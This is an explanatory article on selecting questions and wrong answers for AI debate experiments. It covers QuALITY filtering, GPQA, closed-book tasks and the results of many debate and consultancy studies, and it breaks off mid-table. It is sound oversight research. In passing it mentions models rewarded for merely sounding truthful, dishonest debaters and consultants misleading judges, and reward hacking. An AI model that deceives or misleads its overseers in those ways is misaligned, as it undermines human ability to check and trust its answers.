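# Choosing questions and wrong answers for AI debate experiments

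## What is a debate experiment, and why does it need specially chosen questions?

A debate experiment tests whether a judge can find the right answer to a question by reading an argument between two debaters who know more than the judge does. For example, the debaters may have a text that the judge can't read. The experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one to each debater. The judge reads the transcript of the debate and picks an answer. The experimenter knows which answer is correct and counts how often the judge picks it. The debaters and judge may be people or AI systems, and in recent work they are usually large language models.

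Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two AI systems would argue in front of a human, who would decide which of them won. Developers already train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman gives the example of a model that proposes candidate drugs for a new disease. The proposal is useless if nobody has grounds to trust it. An opponent with an incentive to expose errors might supply those grounds, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

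In the cases that matter most, no one knows the answer, so no one can check whether the judge got it right. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Researchers have mostly worked that way since, so their results depend partly on the choice of questions.

### How a debate runs

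Michael and colleagues ran debates with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge reads a question about a science-fiction story, but not the story itself, and gives a probability for each answer. Both debaters have the story. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and debaters take turns. A debater's turn can be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marks as verbatim. The judge decides when to stop and incurs a small penalty for every extra round, because without a limit the debaters would eventually quote the whole story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds.

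The honest debater argues for the answer labelled correct, and the dishonest debater argues for the other. These names describe only the assignment. An honest debater can misread the story and say something false, and a dishonest debater may be defending the truth if the label is wrong.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters chose their own answers. Michael and colleagues assign the answers instead, as do most later experiments. This guarantees that one side is right and the other wrong, but someone has to supply the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this by letting one model propose its own solution and a second model agree or disagree with it, so the errors under debate are ones a model made itself.

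### What the judge's score gets compared with

A judge who is right 82% of the time after a debate may have learned a lot from it or nothing. In an invented example, judges are asked why a lighthouse keeper in a story lets the supply boat leave without him. The answer labelled correct is that he is waiting for his brother, and the wrong answer is that he fears the harbour inspector. Suppose that 100 judges answer this question under each of four conditions (all the numbers are illustrative).

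Under the naive baseline, judges see only the question and the two answers. Say 55 of 100 judges pick the brother. The five above an even split may be due to chance, a hint in the wording, or memories of the story. Under the expert topline, judges read the whole story, and 95 of 100 pick the brother. The other five misread it or found an interpretation that makes the inspector a reasonable answer.

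Consultancy gives the judge one expert instead of two. The consultant has read the story and argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Of the 50 judges whose consultant argues for the brother, 46 agree. Of the 50 whose consultant argues for the inspector, 26 still pick the brother, so 72 of the 100 judges answer correctly. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, the same as guessing.

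If 82 judges pick the brother after a debate, debate beats the naive baseline by 27 points and consultancy by 10. A claim that debate "helps" by some number of points means little unless readers know what debate is being compared with. The table shows these invented figures beside those Khan and colleagues measured in 2023 and early 2024 with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant.

| Condition | What the judge gets besides the question and answers | Lighthouse question (illustrative) | Khan and colleagues, model judges | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
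| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive baseline | Nothing | 55% | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | One expert's case for an assigned answer | 72% | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | Both experts' cases | 82% | 76% | 88% |
| Expert topline | The full text | 95% | 92.5% | Not run |

Debate beats the naive baseline by 28 points for both model and human judges. It beats consultancy by 22 points for models but only 10 for people, because consultants helped people a lot even though half of them argued for a wrong answer.

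Researchers disagree about whether consultancy is a fair comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater cannot tell good answers from bad and the model exploits this. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but they said it was probably a weak baseline because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A real assistant is right more often than that, so Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the naive baseline, and on tasks with no hidden text, debate beat it narrowly or not at all.

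### Three kinds of gap between judge and debaters

Khan and colleagues sort debate experiments by how the judge differs from the debaters. With an information asymmetry, the same model can fill all three roles, but only the debaters may read the text. With a capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is a weaker model or a non-expert person. In the symmetric case, one model with one set of information argues both sides and then judges, using debate to improve its own answers.

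Irving and Askell built an early prototype in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. Two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could not see the picture. Debaters could draw rectangles to show where they claimed an ear was, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to a smaller and smaller patch of the picture.

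When Khan and colleagues tried all three arrangements with 2023 models, debate helped only when they hid a text from the judge. In the symmetric case, GPT-4 was less accurate after a debate than when it answered directly on nine of ten benchmarks. With a capability gap, Claude 2 did no better judging GPT-4 debaters than answering alone. They argue that a judge with relevant knowledge can disregard the transcript, whereas a judge without the story has to use it. They also suspected that the weaker judge was bad at weighing arguments.

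Hiding a text from the judge is convenient but artificial. Kenton and colleagues object that a superhuman system would exceed its supervisors in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in access to a text, so experiments should try to reproduce those differences. Results from hidden-text debates could also depend more on how well debaters find quotations than on how well they argue.

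Newer models have made the capability gap worth testing again, but the results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues used programming and visual-logic problems with no hidden information, and the judge reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

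In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a real gain but still not far above 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

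The size of the gap also matters for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters using a judge's verdicts as the reward, and then weakened the judge. Adding a rebuttal brought accuracy under the weakened judge almost back to what the standard judge had achieved without the extra rebuttal. But when nothing is hidden from the judge, the experimenter has to find questions that the judge cannot handle alone. For instance, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares protocols on questions beyond the judge's baseline ability.

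### Four demands on a question

The experiment gives a valid measurement only if the answer labelled correct is in fact correct, because a judge who rightly rejects a bad label is marked wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters after each session how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it entirely arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right another 3%. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would score about 92.5%.

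The judge must also be unable to answer the question before the debate. Questions about fiction that the judge has never read work well. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident. It is harder to find questions that model judges can't already answer. Those that Carro and colleagues tested averaged 79.6% on the specific questions before any debate, unless the researchers first induced a belief in them. That leaves little headroom, the distance between the naive baseline and the highest accuracy the labels allow.

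Debaters have to know the answer or be able to work it out. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because GPT-4 scored below 40% on it and so had plenty to learn as a judge. But GPT-4 was also the debater, and their impression, which they call anecdotal, was that it knew too little to argue persuasively for either side.

It must also be possible to argue for the wrong answer. Irving and Askell note that if there is no plausible case for it, honesty wins however poor the judge is. In the extreme case, a dishonest debater concedes that its assigned answer is wrong. If it did this every time, the judge would get a perfect score and the experimenter would learn nothing. A clumsy lie can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only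 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could catch it lying.

Other requirements in Irving and Askell's list depend on the rules of the debate as well as on the question. The judge needs something to check, since there may be no way to tell which debater is right about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The complete argument for the right answer should also be too long to fit in the debate, or the honest debater could just write it out.

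These demands conflict, because a wrong answer becomes easier to defend as it gets closer to being true. If the lighthouse keeper really has been dodging the inspector for half the story, the inspector makes a much better wrong answer, but some careful readers will think it is the right one. Something like this can happen with real questions, such as one from Carro and colleagues about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The statement labelled true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the one labelled false is that it paid for exploratory research and later gave up on the idea as unviable. Yet the federal government did fund a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress stopped the money in 1971, so the dishonest debater has a decent case. The researchers report that no domain experts verified the statements.

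The other conflict comes from difficulty. Whatever makes a question hard for the judge may also make it hard for the debaters, most obviously when both are language models of similar ability, and then both debaters are making confident guesses. Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to avoid this, because the debaters can look up the answer and the judge cannot. This largely explains why so much of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, even though the gap between what the debaters and the judge can see is artificial.

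Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions and false statements. Most other researchers start from an existing multiple-choice set, usually with several wrong options per question, so before the first debate they must decide which questions to keep and which wrong option the dishonest debater will defend.

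## How are hard reading-comprehension questions picked?

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") to test whether language models could understand long documents. They didn't design it for debate, but they had several people answer and rate every question, and published those answers and ratings. An experimenter planning a debate can therefore check how many people got a question wrong, and whether they thought it was fair, before deciding to use it.

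### Building QuALITY

QuALITY has 6,737 questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The stories are mostly science fiction and mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other texts are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other non-fiction.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text. Each read the whole text and wrote ten questions about it, with four options per question. Writers earned a bonus for every question that careful readers answered correctly and hurried readers got wrong, which gave them a reason to make the wrong options tempting.

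Two groups of validators then answered the questions. In the timed group, five people answered each question. Each person read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose. The untimed validators read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took nearly an hour. Three untimed validators answered each question in the training split (the data for training models), and five answered each question in the development and test splits (the data for evaluating them).

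The untimed validators also judged whether each question had a single best answer and how much of the text a reader would need to answer it: a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, at least a third, or most of it. They named the best "distractor" among the options they had not chosen, and most debate experiments have since given that option to the dishonest debater.

The official answer is the one that most annotators chose, even if the writer intended another. Pang and colleagues dropped any question without a majority answer, and any that most validators considered ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of the original 7,620 questions. They kept the answers to the test split private, so debate experiments draw on the 4,609 questions in the other two splits.

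### The HARD subset

A question belongs to QuALITY's HARD subset if more than half of the timed validators got it wrong. The subset contains 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the set. Pang and colleagues required only a majority of untimed validators to answer a question correctly. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both describe HARD questions as ones that every untimed validator answered correctly, but they added that filter themselves.

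The 45-second test removes questions that a reader can answer by searching for a phrase. A debate judge has no text to search and chooses between two options instead of four, so the judge may still be able to guess the answer to a HARD question. HARD questions are somewhat harder to guess, though. The best of the 2021 models that saw only the question and options scored 43.3% on the whole test split and 38.2% on its HARD questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing on either set.

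Validators rated HARD questions as needing only slightly more reading than the others, which Pang and colleagues call EASY. They said that 81% of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph of context, compared with 74% of EASY ones. The two groups differ more clearly in how often new readers agreed with the official answer. Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to three new readers each, with no time limit, and took the majority answer. It matched the official answer for 97% of the EASY questions but only 89% of the HARD ones.

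Hurried readers get some questions wrong because the answer takes work to find, and others because the answer is doubtful even to someone who has read the whole text. An experimenter who selects questions that people got wrong will get more of both kinds.

### Five conditions for keeping a question

Khan and colleagues tried to keep the questions that take work and discard the doubtful ones. A question had to meet all five of these conditions:

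1. Every untimed validator chose the official answer. This removes questions where even one careful reader preferred another option, perhaps because the story supports two readings. The condition is stricter in the development split, where five people had to agree instead of three. If each validator had a 90% chance of choosing the official answer (an illustrative figure), 73% of questions would pass with three validators and 59% with five.

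2. Fewer than half of the timed validators chose the official answer. This is the HARD condition again, and it removes questions that people can answer by skimming. With five votes, at most two can be right.

3. Every untimed validator called the question answerable and unambiguous. QuALITY itself only requires a majority to say so. This removes questions where a validator picked the official answer but thought another option was just as good, or wasn't sure what the question meant.

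4. The untimed validators' average rating for the context needed was at least 1.5. If the four possible ratings count as 1 to 4, this removes questions for which most validators thought a sentence or two was enough. An honest debater could settle such a question by quoting the sentence.

5. The official answer was the one the writer had intended. This may look redundant when the validators are unanimous, but they could all have agreed on an option that the writer considered wrong. Perhaps the writer misread the story, or worded the question so badly that everyone took it to mean something else.

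The context condition is the least reliable of these, because validators barely agreed about how much context a question needed. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The median was 0.71 for the answers but only 0.12 for the context ratings. Different validators could easily have changed whether a question near the threshold passed. The timed votes are also noisy, since each question has only five.

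Unanimous validators don't guarantee a sound question either. Michael and colleagues also required every untimed validator to have chosen the official answer. When they reviewed the human debates that judges had got wrong, they blamed a bad question in 13% of them (about three of 25). In these cases, the official answer was plainly wrong or the question assumed something false about the story. One debater had a reason to look for such flaws, because they had to argue for the other answer.

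Removing every question that a single sentence could settle also makes the honest debater's job harder. Khan and colleagues read all the transcripts where their human judges chose the wrong answer. In 26% of the debates among them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. A judge who picks the wrong answer in such a debate may still have weighed the evidence sensibly.

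### Which stories, and how many questions

Khan and colleagues used only the Gutenberg stories. General knowledge is little help with questions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, whereas someone who follows the news might guess the answer to a question about a *Slate* article on the economy. The restriction excludes few questions, because 82% of the HARD subset comes from Gutenberg. Human judges are unlikely to have read these stories, although they may be in a language model's training data.

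Khan and colleagues followed two more rules when picking questions for human judges. They never used two questions about the same story, because a judge might answer the second with what they had learned from the first. Model judges start afresh with every question, so they could see several about one story. The researchers also read every question with its two remaining answers and removed those that no longer made sense, for example because one of the two answers was "all of the above".

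This left 400 questions from the training split and 291 from the development split for model judges. For human judges, it left 200 questions from the two splits combined, in sets of 153 and 47. The researchers spent weeks trying out debaters and prompts in smaller experiments, then used the set of 47 for the final test.

The 200 questions are nearly as many as QuALITY allows at one question per story, because its training and development splits contain 204 Gutenberg stories in total. More judges would give a more precise estimate of accuracy on each question, but they wouldn't make the questions more varied.

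### How other experiments filtered QuALITY

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, chose each question from a draft of QuALITY by first looking at its wrong answers. They kept a question only if it had a wrong answer that had fooled at least three of the five timed validators, or that more than half of the untimed validators had named as the best distractor.

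This differs from the HARD condition in both directions. A question would be HARD if three timed validators each chose a different wrong option, but that would not satisfy the first of these tests. A question could also qualify through the untimed validators' ratings even if most timed validators had answered it correctly. A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), reused the same questions and arguments and added a round of replies.

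Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, filtered much less. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 1,252 questions from the training split. Pang and colleagues counted 1,251 HARD questions in that split, only 1,056 of them about Gutenberg stories, so Arnesen and colleagues appear to have trained on practically every HARD question, including those about magazine articles. They tested the model on 433 HARD questions from the development split, after removing any whose story had appeared in the debate transcripts they trained on.

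| Experiment | Test of difficulty | Checks on the answer beyond QuALITY's own | Texts | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One wrong option fooled at least 3 of 5 timed validators, or most untimed validators called it the best distractor | None; ambiguous questions dropped later using QuALITY's ratings | Mostly science fiction | 1,472 questions released |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Same as one turn | Same as one turn | Same as one turn | Drawn from the one-turn questions |
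| Michael and colleagues | HARD, and more than a sentence or two of context needed | All untimed validators correct | Gutenberg only | 154 debates between people |
| Khan and colleagues | HARD, and an average context rating of at least 1.5 | All untimed validators correct and satisfied with the question; writer's answer matches | Gutenberg only | 400 and 291 questions for model judges, 153 and 47 for human judges |
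| Arnesen and colleagues | HARD | None stated | Apparently all of QuALITY | 433 test questions |

Ansh Radhakrishnan ran a parallel project at Anthropic in 2023. Khan and colleagues describe it as single-turn debate on QuALITY, with model judges and with debaters trained by reinforcement learning. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the training did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy.

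### What the judges scored

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. A gap that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). The comparison is imperfect because the researchers began collecting data in February 2023 but didn't introduce consultancy until June, and some of the debaters had changed by then.

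Human consultants convinced the judge of the wrong answer 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have exposed the lie. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancy, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy did not differ detectably between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes.

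Khan and colleagues got much better results from model debaters later that year, with accuracy after debate reaching 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges. Their filters were similar to those of Michael and colleagues, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement. They used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument so that another model could pick the most persuasive. But human judges also did well in the first batch, which used an older GPT-4 without this selection step. Across all batches with GPT-4 models, human accuracy after debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%. Different prompts, judges and rules may explain much of the improvement.

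The exact size of the human judges' 28-point gain over the naive baseline is uncertain, because the two scores may come from different questions. Khan and colleagues measured the 60% baseline in January 2024 on a batch of 24 questions, whereas the 88% came from a test on 47 questions that had begun in December. They say that each batch had different questions, but the ten batches they list add up to 247, more than the 200 usable questions, so there may have been some overlap. Part of the gain could therefore reflect a difference in difficulty, though only an extraordinary difference would account for all of it. The 10-point advantage over consultancy doesn't have this problem, since both protocols used the same 47 questions.

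Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and used it as the judge. It was 77% accurate with debate and 68% accurate with ordinary consultancy. They also tried two stronger forms of consultancy. When the judge assessed a separate consultant for each answer and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, accuracy was 72%. When the judge read both consultants' arguments side by side, accuracy was 75%. The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage here came from giving the judge a case for both answers rather than from the debaters' replies.

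The percentages from these experiments are not directly comparable. Arnesen and colleagues did not require validators to be unanimous, so more of their questions probably have doubtful answers, and they used a much smaller model as the debater. The more recent experiments don't resolve the comparison, because Elasky and colleagues and Carro and colleagues tested 2025 and 2026 models on other kinds of questions.

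### Why debate didn't help in the 2022 experiments

Both experiments by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate, but the judges' tasks differed. In the one-turn experiment, a writer argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short extracts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to answer. During that time they could look at the whole story and click on an extract to jump to its place in the text.

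Parrish and colleagues found that judges who had only the story were right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72% to 74% when judges also had the extracts, and 68% to 72% when they had the story, the extracts and the arguments. The extracts helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer could answer the other, so they added counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment. They also chose the more accurate half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, again with the story in front of them, and let them abstain. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and between 72% and 73% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically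 significant.

Judges in these experiments could skim the story, while judges in the later ones knew only what the debaters chose to reveal. Khan and colleagues' judges improved from 60% to 88% accuracy when they were given quotations and arguments instead of no information. Parrish and colleagues also gave the quotations to the comparison group, so they measured only whether the arguments helped.

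The two groups' results are compatible on that narrower point. In one test, Khan and colleagues gave model judges only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone, which gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead.

Because judges had the story, they could also ignore the debate. When Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the one-turn judges, 21 said they had stopped using the arguments or had never used them, usually because they found the arguments misleading.

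Other differences could also matter, such as the length of the debates and the skill of the people involved. The number of turns seems a less likely explanation, because Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge was just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. However, their debaters were small models that may not have been very good at rebuttal.

The questions may also have played a part. After reading a sample of the two-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues concluded that there were two kinds. In one kind, one answer is clearly right and the other is false. For example, in one story an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, and the two answers are that it will deliver them to its masters or to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, so the writer defending that answer had to invent them.

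Other questions ask for an interpretation, and both answers can be defended. One asks what showed the humility of a space pilot named Si. The official answer is that he didn't realise he would be a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the wrong one is that he behaved quaintly at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A judge could follow both arguments and still have to guess which answer the question's author had in mind. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. Their selection method may have favoured these questions, since it selected for tempting wrong answers without requiring careful readers to agree on the right one.

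## Do graduate-science and other closed-book questions leave a gap for debate to close?

A chemistry question usually has a more definite answer than a question about a fictional pilot's humility. If the debaters know some chemistry and the judge doesn't, the experimenter also doesn't have to hide a text from the judge. In closed-book questions like these, everyone sees the same question and options, so any gap between the debaters and the judge must come from what they know or how well they reason.

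Hiding a story from the judge puts the judge at a disadvantage on almost every question about it. With closed-book questions, the experimenter has to look for ones the debaters can answer and the judge can't, and the set of such questions changes whenever a new model comes out.

### Building GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) wrote *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly for experiments like these. They wanted questions that a specialist could answer but a clever outsider couldn't, even with a search engine. Five of the eight authors also worked on the human debates about QuALITY.

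They hired 61 people who had a PhD in one of the three sciences or were studying for one. One specialist wrote a question with four options and an explanation of the answer. A second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third answered the new version. Then three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, tried it. They could use the whole web except for AI assistants, and they spent over half an hour on each question on average. As with QuALITY, writers earned bonuses for questions that the informed group got right and the uninformed group got wrong.

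Rein and colleagues released three nested sets:

- The extended set has 546 questions, which is nearly everything they collected.
- The main set has 448. At least one of the two validating specialists chose the official answer, and at least one of the three non-experts didn't.
- The Diamond set has 198. Both specialists chose the official answer, and at most one non-expert did.

Specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. These human scores are for the whole collection; human scores on Diamond are biased because the same people's answers decided which questions went into it. The best GPT-4 system that Rein and colleagues tried scored 39%.

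The gap looks promising for a debate between human specialists in front of a non-expert, although specialists who miss a quarter or more of the questions will sometimes argue without knowing the right answer. No model in 2023 could serve as the specialist.

### GPT-4 as debater and judge

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried closed-book debate with little success. GPT-4 filled every role, and it could already answer more than 70% of the questions on each of the ten benchmarks correctly when asked directly, so the debaters had little to add.

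The comparison was also demanding. On each benchmark, debate had to beat the best of four ways of asking GPT-4 alone: with no examples, with five examples, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to plan before solving. Taking the best of four scores will slightly overstate how well GPT-4 does alone, because the top score will owe something to luck.

Debate won only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit popular misconceptions from models. On these questions, a model may have the right information but not use it when it answers straight away, and an opposing argument may prompt the model to use it.

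The researchers also had trouble with MMLU, a large set of school and college exam questions, because it was often very hard to write a persuasive case for the wrong answer, and the debater assigned to that answer tended to concede.

Khan and colleagues tried GPQA afterwards, but the debaters seemed to know too little to argue well. This isn't surprising when the same model fills every role, because if GPT-4 doesn't know an answer as a judge, it's unlikely to know it as a debater. Debate can then help only on questions that the model can work out with the extra time and prodding of a debate.

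### Questions the debaters know and the judge doesn't

A closed-book question is useful only if it is hard enough that the judge can't answer it and easy enough that the debaters can. To see how much this matters, suppose an experimenter has 100 questions with two options each, in a made-up example. The debaters and the judge both know the answer to 60 of them, only the debaters know 15, only the judge knows 5, and nobody knows the remaining 20. Anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses. Suppose also that debate works perfectly, so the judge always ends up with the right answer if the debaters know it and never loses a right answer it already had.

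| Questions kept (illustrative) | Number | Judge alone | Judge after a perfect debate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 82.5% | 90% | 7.5 points |
| Those the debaters know | 75 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Those the judge doesn't know | 35 | 50% | 71% | 21 points |
| Those the debaters know and the judge doesn't | 15 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

The debaters, the judge and the protocol are the same in every row. Keeping only questions the debaters know the answers to does little by itself, because models tend to know the same things, so the judge can answer most of the remaining questions too. Keeping only questions the judge doesn't know the answers to helps more, but the debaters don't know the answers to over half of those either. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4 and GPQA.

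The main reason to keep only questions the debaters know the answers to is that it makes a failure easier to interpret. If a judge learns nothing from debaters who were guessing, the experimenter can't tell whether debate is a bad protocol or the debaters didn't know enough. If the debaters knew the answers and the judge still learned nothing, the problem is in the arguments or the judge.

But the filter removes the questions that the stronger model gets wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor is most needed. It also requires an answer key, which nobody has in the situation that debate is meant for. A high score on filtered questions is therefore evidence about debates between well-informed debaters, but much weaker evidence about how often a judge would be right if the debaters were sometimes confidently wrong.

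One correct answer doesn't prove that the debater knows the answer, either. In the example above, a debater that guesses would get 10 of the 20 unknown questions right, and a filter based on one attempt would keep those 10. Asking each question several times, or with all four original options, removes most of these lucky guesses.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested closed-book debate much more broadly in 2024. They used nine tasks, took 128 questions from each, and generated about five million model responses. Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge, five were closed-book, and one combined questions with images that everyone could see. Every question had to have exactly two options, which took different amounts of work:

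| Task | What it asks | Hidden from the judge | Source of the two options | Questions eligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story | Correct answer and best distractor | The 400 training questions that Khan and colleagues had filtered |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article | Already had two | No filter stated |
| GPQA-extractive | Graduate science | An expert's explanation of the answer | Correct answer and a random wrong option | No filter stated |
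| GPQA | Graduate science | Nothing | Correct answer and a random wrong option | The full set |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Nothing | Correct answer and a random wrong option | All subjects except business ethics |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | Nothing | Correct answer and a random wrong option | No filter stated |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school maths | Nothing | Two programs written by a model, one giving the right result and one a wrong result | No filter stated |
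| PrOntoQA | Logical deduction | Nothing | A correct chain of reasoning and a copy with its statements negated | No filter stated |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing | Correct answer and a random wrong option | The 2,035 questions that came with an explanation |

They left out business ethics because its questions lack clearly right and wrong answers. Apart from QuALITY, they didn't select questions that were hard for the judge, and they didn't check that the debaters could answer them. So their closed-book results are close to the top row of the invented table, where every question is kept.

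The two versions of GPQA cover the same science, but in the extractive version the debaters can read an expert's explanation. This fixes the problem Khan and colleagues ran into, since the debaters no longer need to know any chemistry. But the dishonest debater now has to build its case from a text written to show that its answer is wrong.

In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and four models of different strengths served as judges. On the tasks with a hidden text, debate beat the naive baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Every judge did best when it could read the text itself, so the judges could use the information, but the debaters passed on only part of it.

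On the closed-book tasks, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, but one p-value of 0.037 among this many comparisons is weak evidence. On the image questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could see pictures, the difference between debate and direct answering was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

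These figures are averages over all tasks of a given type. They pool grade-school arithmetic, which a judge may find easy, with graduate chemistry, which the debaters may find impossible. The average could easily hide a benefit on questions of intermediate difficulty.

Other findings suggest that the judges didn't rely much on the debaters when no text was hidden. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy on the hidden-text tasks but made little difference on closed-book tasks. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges that did their own reasoning disregarded better reasoning in the transcript. They also point out that developers train and select models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

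They read 24 closed-book debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 used questions from TruthfulQA, and in half of these the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer. So a closed-book question can be as open to interpretation as a question about a story.

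The study also tested a model arguing for the answer it believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of closed-book questions. When it acted as a lone consultant, judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent arguing for the other answer, judges caught many more of its mistakes but lost some accuracy on the questions it had got right. This is one of the better results for debate in the study, and it comes from the 16% of questions that Gemini got wrong, which a filter on the debater's knowledge would have removed.

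### Five debaters and their judges

Elasky and colleagues (2026) studied the window itself. They surveyed existing benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or badly labelled, so they chose two of the hardest they could find whose answers a computer can check. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120-problem evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that transforms a pattern of coloured squares from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

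In debate, the judge hears from both the proposer of a solution and its critic, while in consultancy it hears only from the proposer. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that approved every solution would therefore score badly even if most solutions were right.

| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy (macro-F1) |
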